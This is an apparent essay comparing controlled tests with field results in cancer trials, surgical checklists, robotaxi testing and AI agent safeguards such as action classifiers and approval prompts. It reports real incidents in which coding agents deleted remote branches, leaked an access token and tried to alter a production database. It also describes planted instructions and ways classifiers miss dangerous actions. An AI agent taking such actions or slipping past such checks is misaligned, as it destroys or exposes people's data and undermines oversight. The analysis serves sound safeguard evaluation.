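# Why controlled tests overstate field results in medicine, driving automation and robotics, and what this means for testing AI agent safeguards

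## Efficacy, effectiveness and agent safeguards

Efficacy is how well an intervention works under controlled, favourable conditions, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. A drug may cure nearly every volunteer who takes each dose in front of a nurse, yet do little for a town where half the patients stop taking it after a week. Medical researchers worked out the distinction in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers who test driving systems and robots use different names for much the same problem. It now matters for software too, because companies let AI systems run commands on live computers and rely on safeguards to stop them from irreversibly deleting or leaking data.

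### Where the terms come from

In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967), Schwartz and Lellouch argued that people who plan medical trials often confuse two questions: whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, and whether it does work under usual ones. An explanatory trial addresses the first question to gain understanding, while a pragmatic trial addresses the second to decide which of two treatments to prefer.

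Their example was an imaginary drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. A trial to find out whether the drug sensitises tumours would make the comparison group wait 30 days too, so that the delay is the same in both groups. A trial to decide how to treat patients would start the comparison group on radiotherapy at once, since no doctor would delay it for a month without a reason. If the delay does more harm than the sensitising does good, patients given the drug could do better than the comparison group in the first trial and worse in the second, and both results would be correct. Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *The differences and overlaps between explanatory and pragmatic controlled trials*, point out that no two-group trial can answer both questions here, though a three-group trial can.

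*Making trials matter* lists the usual contrasts between explanatory and pragmatic trials. An explanatory trial tends to have a well-resourced setting, highly selected participants and strict enforcement of the treatment, while a pragmatic one tends to take nearly everyone with the condition and let staff apply the treatment as they normally would. Most trials fall somewhere in between. Thorpe and colleagues introduced a tool in *A pragmatic-explanatory continuum indicator summary (PRECIS)* (2009) that rates a trial on ten separate scales (nine in the later version).

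Haynes's *Can it work?* (1999) credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with three terms: efficacy (can it work?), effectiveness (does it work in practice?) and efficiency (is it worth the resources?). But the title of Cochrane's *Effectiveness and efficiency* (1972) has only two of them, and he used "effectiveness" in a different sense. Berg's *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice* (2021) explains that Cochrane used it for the causal effect of a treatment, which most people now call efficacy. He knew "efficacy" was the usual word but disliked it. He used "efficiency" for how a treatment is put into clinical practice, including its cost and the best use of staff and equipment. Haynes's terms are clearer, but usage in health research is still inconsistent, as *The terminology conflict on efficacy and effectiveness in healthcare* points out.

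### The same pair in driving and robotics

For a driving system, the controlled test is in a simulator or on a closed track, while ordinary use is on public roads, with weather, other drivers and an owner who may not have read the manual. For a robot, the controlled test is usually a simulation, while ordinary use involves a physical machine handling physical objects. Roboticists call the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in physical use the reality gap.

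Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a hypothetical robot controller that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact when run on a real robot, because the simulator idealised the give in the gripper and ran on a perfectly regular clock. They say a simulator is good for cheap, repeatable, low-risk exploration, but cannot establish how a system will behave in the world unless someone has calibrated it and checked that its results transfer.

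The comparison with medicine is imperfect in one respect, because even the most artificial drug trial treats real patients, whereas a simulator replaces the world with a model of it. A simulated test can therefore misrepresent the mechanism, as well as use conditions that are too favorable.

### AI agents and irreversible actions

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Today, most are built around a large language model. An agent runs commands, edits files, queries databases or sends requests over a network, and uses the result of each step in the next.

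An action is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort or expense. It may destroy the only copy of something, or give other people something such as a password, a customer list or a payment. Reversibility depends as much on the environment as on the command. For example, programmers can undo an edit to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, but may be unable to undo the same edit on a machine without backups.

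*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic's account of a safeguard for its coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (lines of work stored on a shared server). Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was working on the user's task but went beyond what the user intended. Agents can also cause harm by following instructions that attackers plant in a web page or file, or by misjudging what a command will affect.

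### The main safeguards

An agent safeguard is a mechanism that prevents or limits harmful actions by an agent that uses tools. The most familiar is the approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action. Claude Code shows these prompts by default, and users accept 93% of them. That rate is hard to interpret by itself because most proposed actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would accept most of them. But Anthropic reports that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention.

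Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment where it can act without affecting live systems, so a bad command can't damage anything valuable. Sandboxes need upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Permission limits are a milder measure. They leave the agent on the live system but restrict which tools, files and credentials it can use, for instance by letting it read a database but not write to it.

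An action classifier is a model that judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it. In Anthropic's version, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the check. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Only flagged actions go on to the second stage, which reasons at length before deciding. The classifier's input is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the verdict. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a person.

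### Misses and false alarms

A classifier can fail in two directions. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through (the false-negative rate). Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate). Anthropic published both rates along with the sizes of its test sets, and the approximate counts follow from these by arithmetic:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
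|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 17% (9 of 52), and the false-alarm rate is 0.4% (40 of 10,000). The miss rate is much less certain. With only 52 dangerous actions, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to about 30%. Anthropic also drew those 52 from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

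The "Blocked" column can't be used to estimate what share of blocks would be correct in real work, because its two rows come from separate collections and dangerous actions are presumably far rarer in real work. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous. At the same rates, the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so only one block in six would be correct, rather than about half, as in the table.

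There is also a trade-off between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A miss rate is close to meaningless without the false-alarm rate, because a safeguard could achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

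Anthropic also tested the full classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7% of them. The difference between that rate and the 17% it missed among real actions doesn't isolate the gap between laboratory and field, because the two sets also contain different kinds of action. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated a loose remark by the user as consent. Attempts to leak data may seldom lead to that mistake.

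### Field effect as a product

Epidemiologists have a simple way to approach questions like how much harm a safeguard that did well in a test will prevent once people use it. In *The measurement iterative loop* (1985), Tugwell, Bennett and colleagues proposed a framework for following a health problem from its burden to the results of treatment. Their measure of community effectiveness multiplies five quantities, which *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation* lists as efficacy, the accuracy of screening or diagnosis, compliance by health workers, adherence by patients, and coverage.

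The product can be very small. *The impact of pastoralist mobility on tuberculosis control in Ethiopia* applied this type of calculation to tuberculosis treatment and put community effectiveness at 6.3% nationally and between 0.01% and 1.2% for mobile herding communities. The health system detected an estimated 69.1% of cases nationally, compared with 19.1% to 34.0% in the herding areas, and further losses followed at later steps.

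For an agent safeguard, three factors cover most of the ground:

field effect = efficacy in use × share of dangerous actions that reach the safeguard × share of sessions in which it is on

Efficacy in use is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard stops, among those that reach it in ordinary work. For a classifier, it equals one minus the miss rate in the field. The second factor is below one whenever some actions bypass the check. For example, many Claude Code users had set up blanket rules that allowed certain commands. Anthropic's new mode drops the broadest of these rules because they would have let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. The third factor falls whenever somebody turns the safeguard off.

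Take a purely hypothetical safeguard with an efficacy in use of 0.90. If 70% of dangerous actions reach it and it is on in 75% of sessions, then

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.47

Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, 250 happen in sessions where the safeguard is off, and another 225 bypass it. The safeguard checks the remaining 525, stops about 472 and misses about 53. Roughly 528 dangerous actions therefore go through, and only the misses, a tenth of that total, are errors that a classifier benchmark would measure. Halving the miss rate would raise the field effect from 0.47 to 0.50, while persuading people to keep the safeguard on in 90% of sessions would raise it to 0.57.

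The multiplication is exact if each share is measured on the actions left from the previous step: the share of dangerous actions that fall in protected sessions, the share of those that reach the safeguard, and the share of those that it stops. *Effective Coverage of Maternal and Newborn Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa* similarly multiplies the quality of a service by the probability of using it, and counts only people who need the service. The result can be wrong when the factors come from separate studies, as they nearly always do. For instance, counting sessions instead of dangerous actions assumes that danger is spread evenly across sessions. If people switch the safeguard off for their riskiest work, so that only half of the dangerous actions fall in protected sessions, the same safeguard stops about 32% of dangerous actions (0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50).

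The product also depends on assumptions that are easier to overlook. One is that a blocked action stays blocked, but an agent allowed to try again could reach the same result with another command. Another is that the safeguard doesn't change how many dangerous actions the agent attempts, but people who trust the safeguard may give the agent riskier tasks. The product also weights all dangerous actions equally, so losing a database counts the same as losing a draft.

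A deeper objection is that a safeguard may have no fixed efficacy to carry from the test into the formula. *The "Efficacy-Effectiveness Gap"* (2016), a review of how medical writers have understood the problem, found three views. One attributes the gap to the realities of the health care system, and another to the method of measuring a drug's effect. The third, which the review favours, treats the gap as an interaction between the drug's biological effect and its context. If something similar holds for safeguards, we learn little about the formula's first factor from a test result of 0.90 and have to measure it in use.

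The baseline for the product is also no protection at all. Anthropic says its classifier, with a 17% miss rate, is a large improvement for someone who had been running the agent with every check disabled, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action.

### Randomization, confounding and intention to treat

The direct way to learn what a safeguard does in the field is to compare people who have it with people who do not. Confounding can distort this comparison when the groups already differed in ways that affect the outcome. Cautious teams may be the first to switch on a classifier, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. Or the teams with the most dangerous work may adopt it, which could make a useful safeguard look harmful.

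Randomization deals with this by assigning the safeguard by chance. Any differences between the groups in caution, skill or risky work are then due to luck, and they matter less as the groups grow. This also applies to differences that nobody recorded, which statistical adjustment cannot correct for directly.

People do not always follow their assignment, so trials use intention to treat, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. If engineers assigned to the classifier turn it off in a quarter of their sessions, those sessions still count as part of the classifier group. Dropping them would bring back confounding, since the sessions in which people turn a safeguard off are unlikely to be typical. Glasziou and colleagues hold that intention to treat should be the primary analysis in both explanatory and pragmatic trials. A trialist who wants to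 know what the treatment would do with full compliance can adjust that result for non-compliance. Unlike discarding the non-compliers, this adjustment will not produce an apparent effect where there is none.

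## How trial results changed in ordinary medical care

Cancer medicine has good measurements of how patients fare outside trials, because public payers record who received a drug and when they died. *Assessing the efficacy‐effectiveness gap for cancer therapies* (Phillips, Parmar and colleagues, 2020) used records from Ontario, Canada, where a provincial programme pays for new cancer drugs. It covered 20 therapies with 29 indications in total (an indication is a condition for which doctors use a drug). For each indication, it compared patients in the landmark trial with Ontario patients who received the same drug.

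Survival was worse in Ontario for 28 of the 29 indications. The median difference was 5.2 months, and the middle half of the differences ran from 3.0 to 12.1 months. Pooling the survival curves gave a hazard ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.80), so at any given time Ontario patients were dying at roughly 1.6 times the rate of trial patients.

For toxicity, Phillips and colleagues compared the share of Ontario patients hospitalized during treatment with the share of trial patients who had a serious adverse event. The Ontario figure was higher by a median of 14 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the survival result because the two measures count different things. For example, a patient may be hospitalized because of the cancer itself.

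American records show a similar pattern. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* describes an analysis of 22 approved cancer drugs in older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme. Survival was shorter than in the trials for 28 of 29 indications, by a median of 6.3 months. The differences ranged from 28.7 months shorter to 2.7 months longer, so the median is a poor estimate for any particular drug.

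### Shorter survival and smaller effects

Phillips and colleagues describe their survival result as lower effectiveness, but it doesn't show that the drugs worked less well. Both groups took the drug, and sicker patients would have died sooner with or without it. To know how much it helped the Ontario patients, we would need to know how long they would have lived without it.

Suppose that a drug raises median survival from 12 months to 18 in a trial, and that treated patients in routine care live for 12 months. The shortfall is 6 months, and at least three different stories fit it:

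| Hypothetical setting | Without the drug | With the drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Routine care, same gain | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Routine care, same proportional gain | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Routine care, drug mostly fails | 11 months | 12 months | 1 month |

A comparison of treated patients includes only the "With the drug" column. Tests of agent safeguards will have the same problem. If a company sees more accidents after release than in its tests, it can't tell whether the safeguard got worse unless it knows how many accidents there would have been without the safeguard.

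Studies of lung cancer suggest that differences between patients explain a good part of the shortfall. *Real-World Data and Evidence in Lung Cancer* reports that patients with metastatic disease who receive chemotherapy or targeted drugs have almost a quarter shorter survival in routine practice than in trials. It attributes part of this gap to the poorer general condition of patients in routine practice, who also stop treatment earlier and receive fewer later treatments.

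*Individual patient data to allow a more elaborated comparison of trial results* used records of individual immunotherapy patients from both the trials and routine care. After adjusting for the recorded differences between these patients, it found a hazard ratio for death of 1.07 in routine care compared with the trials. The confidence interval was wide, so a real difference could remain, but 1.07 is far below the 1.58 that Phillips and colleagues found for a different set of drugs without such an adjustment.

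In kidney cancer, *Advances in immunotherapy for renal cell carcinoma* warns against concluding from a 30–40% survival deficit in routine care that the drugs are biologically less effective there. It lists delayed referral, other illnesses and poor access to care among the causes. It also suggests treating trial efficacy as roughly the upper limit of achievable benefit. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail, because a drug that prevents a fixed proportion of deaths will prevent more deaths per hundred patients in a higher-risk group.

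The benefit seen in trials does not always carry over to ordinary care. If a drug adds a few weeks of life in fit patients, extra toxicity could cancel that gain in frail ones. *Oncologic orphan drugs approved in the EU* reports that 40% of authorised cancer drugs for rare diseases showed no clinically relevant survival gain in routine use, with three months as the threshold. The sample was small, and only half of the drugs had survival data from after approval. Trial results and ordinary care may also differ in quality of life, cost-effectiveness and the time that treatment takes from patients, according to *Efficacy-effectiveness gaps in oncology* (2023).

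### The surgical safety checklist

An approval prompt or a permission rule works only if people use it properly, so its closest equivalent in medicine is probably the surgical safety checklist rather than a drug, which acts on the body even if the doctor isn't paying attention. The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and count the sponges at the end. Like many agent safeguards, the checklist is a quick check just before a step that is hard to undo.

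*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 consecutive patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

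These hospitals had favourable conditions, although they weren't running an idealised experiment on selected patients. Each had a local investigator leading the project, support from its administration, and a full-time data collector. The study's investigators also visited every site, supplied training material, and told each site about the weaknesses found there in the first phase. The intervention therefore included feedback, training and local leadership as well as the list.

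The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% while that share barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%. Better teamwork might explain this, since the list made teams introduce themselves and discuss the operation, but the investigators could not measure how consistently teams did so. The Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them, might also explain it. The results didn't depend on whether an observer was in the room, which is some evidence against this effect, though staff could have known that their hospital was in a study.

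A much larger test followed in Ontario, which required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists from July 2010. Nearly all of them adopted one around that time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, one ending three months before adoption (109,341 procedures) and the other starting three months after it (106,370 procedures).

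| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight pilot hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, 101 Ontario hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight pilot hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, 101 Ontario hospitals | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. That interval is compatible with no benefit or with a useful reduction of up to a fifth, but it rules out a reduction close to the halving in the pilot.

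The headline figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Ontario is rich, and deaths in the pilot's high-income hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not significant either. About 60% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, where few patients die, compared with about 10% in the pilot. Among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not significant. The complication rates are harder to compare because Urbach and colleagues took theirs from administrative records, which are less reliable than the pilot's review of patient charts.

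### Whether hospitals used the list

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. According to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*, he thought the checklist probably failed because it "was not actually used". He also doubted that an effect would show within three months. Leape told AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and had first assumed that something was wrong with the study.

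Ontario hospitals reported using the list in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Direct observation elsewhere gives good reason to distrust such self-reported figures. For *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (2021), Brown, Bermingham and colleagues watched operations at a hospital that had documented 100% compliance and found that the true figure was 3.5%.

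Compliance also seems to depend on how the list arrives. In Auckland, New Zealand, Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy*, watched 100 operations at one of the original pilot hospitals and 100 at a similar neighbour that had adopted the list on its own:

| Stage of the checklist | Pilot hospital | Neighbouring hospital |
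|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 96% | 31% |
| Before incision | 99% | 48% |
| Before leaving the room | 22% | 9% |

When teams at the neighbouring hospital did go through either of the first two stages, more of the people in the room took part than at the pilot hospital, possibly because surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading, while only nurses led at the pilot hospital. So a high completion rate doesn't guarantee that people are paying attention.

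If the list cuts deaths by 47% when a team uses it properly, as in the pilot as a whole, and does nothing otherwise, Leape's explanation requires that Ontario's teams used it properly in about 18% of operations. That figure comes from Ontario's fall in deaths of about 8%. The most favourable end of the confidence interval, a fall of 20%, gives 43%. Both levels are believable given the observations from Auckland, and a Dutch hospital completed the list fully in only 39% of operations after making it mandatory. So the explanation could be right, but the same data also fit a list that teams used fairly often and that never cut deaths by as much as 47%.

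Replying to critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) noted how few people had considered that the checklist itself might not work. They argued that a halving of deaths was larger than the combined benefit of the checklist's parts, and larger than earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths are preventable. They also objected to before-and-after designs, which can make improvements that were already under way look like effects of the intervention.

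They also object that teams tend to skip the list in emergencies, so patients with a completed list were safer to begin with. At the Dutch hospital, compared with the period before the list, the odds ratio for death was 0.23 for patients whose team completed it, 1.16 where the team completed part of it, and 1.57 where the team didn't complete it. Failing to fill in the list can hardly raise the odds of death by 57%, so much of this pattern must be confounding. But the objection has less force against the original pilot, because Haynes and colleagues counted every consecutive patient whether or not the team had used the list.

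Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which hospitals added team training and coaching. Deaths stayed about the same (0.9% before and 1.0% after), although infections after bowel surgery fell by about half. The Ontario researchers pointed out that studies with extensive team training had mostly shown larger benefits, but the American study suggests that training isn't a reliable fix.

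The dispute is partly over whether to ask what the checklist does when teams use it (an explanatory question) or what happens when a government makes hospitals report that they use it (a pragmatic question). A regulator faces the pragmatic question, and the Ontario study answers it even if no team used the checklist. Neither study was randomised. Haynes and colleagues thought they couldn't randomise individual operating rooms because staff would carry the habit from room to room. Urbach and colleagues replied that researchers could randomise whole hospitals instead.

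### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals also have a safeguard that closely resembles an approval prompt. When a doctor orders a drug that may react badly with one the patient already takes, the prescribing software shows a drug-interaction alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Doctors override most of these alerts, and in some hospitals nearly all of them.

An override can be the right decision, so a high override rate does not prove that the alerts have failed, though it is often taken as proof. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the blood levels. Suppose software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 50 point to a serious danger, and doctors override 900. If they read each alert carefully, they might act on all 50 dangerous ones plus 50 others, and the overrides would do no harm. If they instead click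 through without reading, and stop at one alert in ten more or less at random, the override rate is still 90%, but they miss about 45 of the 50 dangers.

A hospital therefore has to review a sample of the orders that doctors placed despite a warning and judge which ones were dangerous. The 93% of permission prompts that Claude Code users accept need the same kind of review. A laboratory test of the alert software wouldn't help much, because it would measure whether the right warning appears, and the protection is lost later, when a tired doctor sees the fortieth warning of the day. Showing fewer alerts might help doctors read each one, but the software would then miss more dangerous orders.

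### Three explanations of the gap

*The “Efficacy-Effectiveness Gap”*, the review that gave the three views of the problem described earlier, was part of GetReal, a European project on reconciling trial evidence with evidence from routine use. The review grouped the literature by explanation but did not measure how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The cases above give some idea of how the explanations differ in practice.

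If the health system causes the shortfall, the treatment works but the system fails to deliver it. This happens when lung cancer patients never reach a later treatment, or when surgical teams tick off a checklist without having the discussion it calls for. Hospitals can improve delivery, and if this explanation is right, outcomes should improve too.

The measurement explanation is that part of the gap comes from how researchers estimate the effect. In the immunotherapy comparison, patients in routine care went longer than trial patients before anyone recorded that their cancer had grown, but they did not live longer. The two settings measured response differently, and if doctors in routine care scan less often, they will notice growth later. Routine care would then look better than the trial even if the treatment worked no better there. Measurement can also exaggerate the benefit in the original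 study, as the before-and-after design of the checklist pilot may have done.

Interaction with context means that an intervention may do more in one place than in another, even when everyone uses it properly and measures it well. At one of the pilot's poorer hospitals, only 29.8% of patients received antibiotics at the right time before the checklist was introduced, and 96.2% did afterwards. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At a richer hospital, where 98.1% of patients already received antibiotics on time, infections fell from 4.0% to 2.0%. Many items on the checklist had been standard in North American hospitals for decades, as Urbach and colleagues pointed out, so there was less for it to correct in Ontario.

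I would expect agent safeguards to behave in the same way. 

An action classifier should prevent fewer losses on a system with good backups and tight permissions than on one with neither, even if its miss rate is the same on both. The review expressed the hope that identifying such contextual factors would help researchers design future trials that better predict results in ordinary use.

### Randomized and observational estimates compared

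There is substantial evidence that trials do not generally overstate effects. In 2014 Anglemyer and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. They gathered earlier reviews that had compared randomized trials with observational studies of the same questions, and found little difference between the two on average. A 2024 update found the same.

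This doesn't contradict the cancer studies. Phillips and colleagues compared how long treated patients lived in two settings, while the Cochrane reviews compared estimates of effect. Each estimate is itself a comparison between treated people and people who were untreated or on another treatment. Survival can therefore be much worse in routine care while the effect stays about the same, as in the second row of the table of hypothetical survival times.

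An average difference near zero can still hide large gaps for individual treatments. Suppose the observational estimate is twice the randomized one for one treatment and half of it for another. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for ratios, 2 and 0.5 average to exactly 1, which looks like perfect agreement but would badly mislead someone deciding about either treatment. Well-known examples of such gaps include the heart drug spironolactone and surgery on the carotid arteries.

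Trials and observational studies can also agree because two errors cancel out. Imagine that a drug cuts deaths by 30% in a trial but by only 15% in ordinary use. If doctors tend to give it to healthier patients, their better health could raise the estimate from an observational study to 30% as well, hiding the drop in effectiveness. The type of study is also an imperfect guide to the setting, since some observational studies come from specialist centres and some randomized trials are pragmatic, meaning they are designed to resemble ordinary care.

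However, if trials routinely overstated effects by a wide margin, errors would be unlikely to cancel so closely across many medical questions. The reviews are therefore a good reason not to discount every trial result by a standard percentage. They are much less useful for judging a single treatment, where the more informative check is to replicate a particular trial as closely as possible using routine records and see whether the result is the same.

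## Simulated miles, test tracks and crashes on public roads

Driving allows an unusually direct check of a controlled test against ordinary use. In 2021 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published simulations of how its software would have handled a set of fatal crashes. Since then its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads without a driver. US regulators require operators to report their crashes, so outsiders can compare the simulated results with what happened on the road.

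### What simulated miles show

Companies often describe virtual testing by mileage. Waymo (2026) refers to "billions of miles in virtual worlds", and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions.

Such a number shows that the company can run its software cheaply and often. It doesn't show how often the software would crash on a road, because somebody chose what happens in those miles. Developers have good reason to skip empty roads and simulate drivers who run red lights or cut across three lanes. To turn the results into a crash rate, they also need to know how common each situation is:

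crash rate = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter)

A simulator can estimate the chance of a crash in each encounter, but the number of encounters per mile has to come from real roads. Suppose the software crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated cut-ins. If drivers cut in like this once every 1,000 miles, the software will crash about once per million miles. If they do it every 100 miles, it will crash about ten times. Running another billion simulated cut-ins wouldn't show which rate is right, and the estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however often it occurs.

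The results also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive, so the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may hit it, though a real driver would have slowed down. Waymo considers this method insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the other traffic reacts according to a model of human drivers. If the simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, an assertive manoeuvre will look safer than it is.

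More miles with the same polite drivers will not reveal that mistake, so repeated miles are not independent evidence, just as polling the same hundred voters a thousand times does not give a sample of 100,000. Developers also tend to fix the software until it passes the scenarios they have, so a pass on a familiar scenario is weaker evidence than a pass on a new one.

*TeraSim* (2025) argues that simulators built on predefined scenarios struggle to estimate real crash rates, and presents one that generates ordinary traffic. In about 6,000 test runs, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human average. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty sensors didn't cause the crashes. Confirming that the rate is right would require a comparison with Autoware's crashes on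 real roads, though the paper treats the result as validation of its method.

Waymo says that driverless miles have no substitute, because they reveal situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since it has far more driverless miles than most of its rivals, but the argument is sound.

### How many clean miles are enough

Real miles avoid the problems of a simulator, but serious crashes are so rare that a clean record may mean little. Suppose that crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

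e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

So after n miles with no crashes, the highest crash rate compatible with the record is about 3/n per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, treats each mile as a trial that the vehicle passes or fails and uses the binomial distribution, which gives almost the same result when failures are rare.

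American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system does no worse, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper limit on the death rate after n miles would rise from 3/n to 4.74/n.

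Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one would be enough to set an upper limit on their rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, because real systems will not have clean records.

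The same bound applies to an AI agent. To show that an agent makes some destructive error at most once in 100,000 sessions, a developer needs about 300,000 test sessions without that error. After 10,000 clean sessions, the developer can claim only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. Even an agent that errs at half the permitted rate, once in 200,000 sessions, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without an error.

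The calculation assumes that the test sessions resemble real use and are independent of each other. A developer who runs 1,000 tasks 300 times each has 300,000 sessions, but they aren't independent if certain tasks trigger the error nearly every time. With 1,000 tasks, the upper limit on the share of such tasks is about 3 in 1,000, and repeating the same tasks won't lower it. Somebody also has to check the sessions well enough to notice an error. A new version of the model may have a different error rate, so the old sessions are a poor guide to it.

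### Waymo's simulated forecast

Replaying known crashes in simulation is one way to make up for the shortage of miles. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had over ten years around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running its service. They then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. For crashes between two vehicles, they ran one simulation with Waymo as the initiator, whose action started the conflict, and another with Waymo as the responder.

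The software avoided every crash as the initiator and 82% as the responder. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that it avoided or softened every crash, including all 20 simulated ones involving a pedestrian or cyclist, except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

The 100% figure is limited evidence of driving skill. Many fatal crashes start with someone speeding or driving drunk, so replacing that person with a sober, law-abiding driver removes the cause before the simulation tests any skill. The 82% figure is more informative because a responder has to deal with somebody else's mistake. Neither figure measures whether the software would cause crashes of its own, since the simulations started from crashes that human drivers had.

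Waymo also compared its software with NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), a model of an attentive human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo ran the model through responder crashes from the same set, excluding those where another car hit from behind, and reported that its software avoided more of them than the model did. But the model covers only the reaction to a conflict, starting from the speed and position Waymo's vehicle already had. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a good driver would have anticipated the conflict and slowed down.

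In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That estimate may well be right for a human who was also driving at 17, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly because there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is examining how the cars behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

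### The crash record

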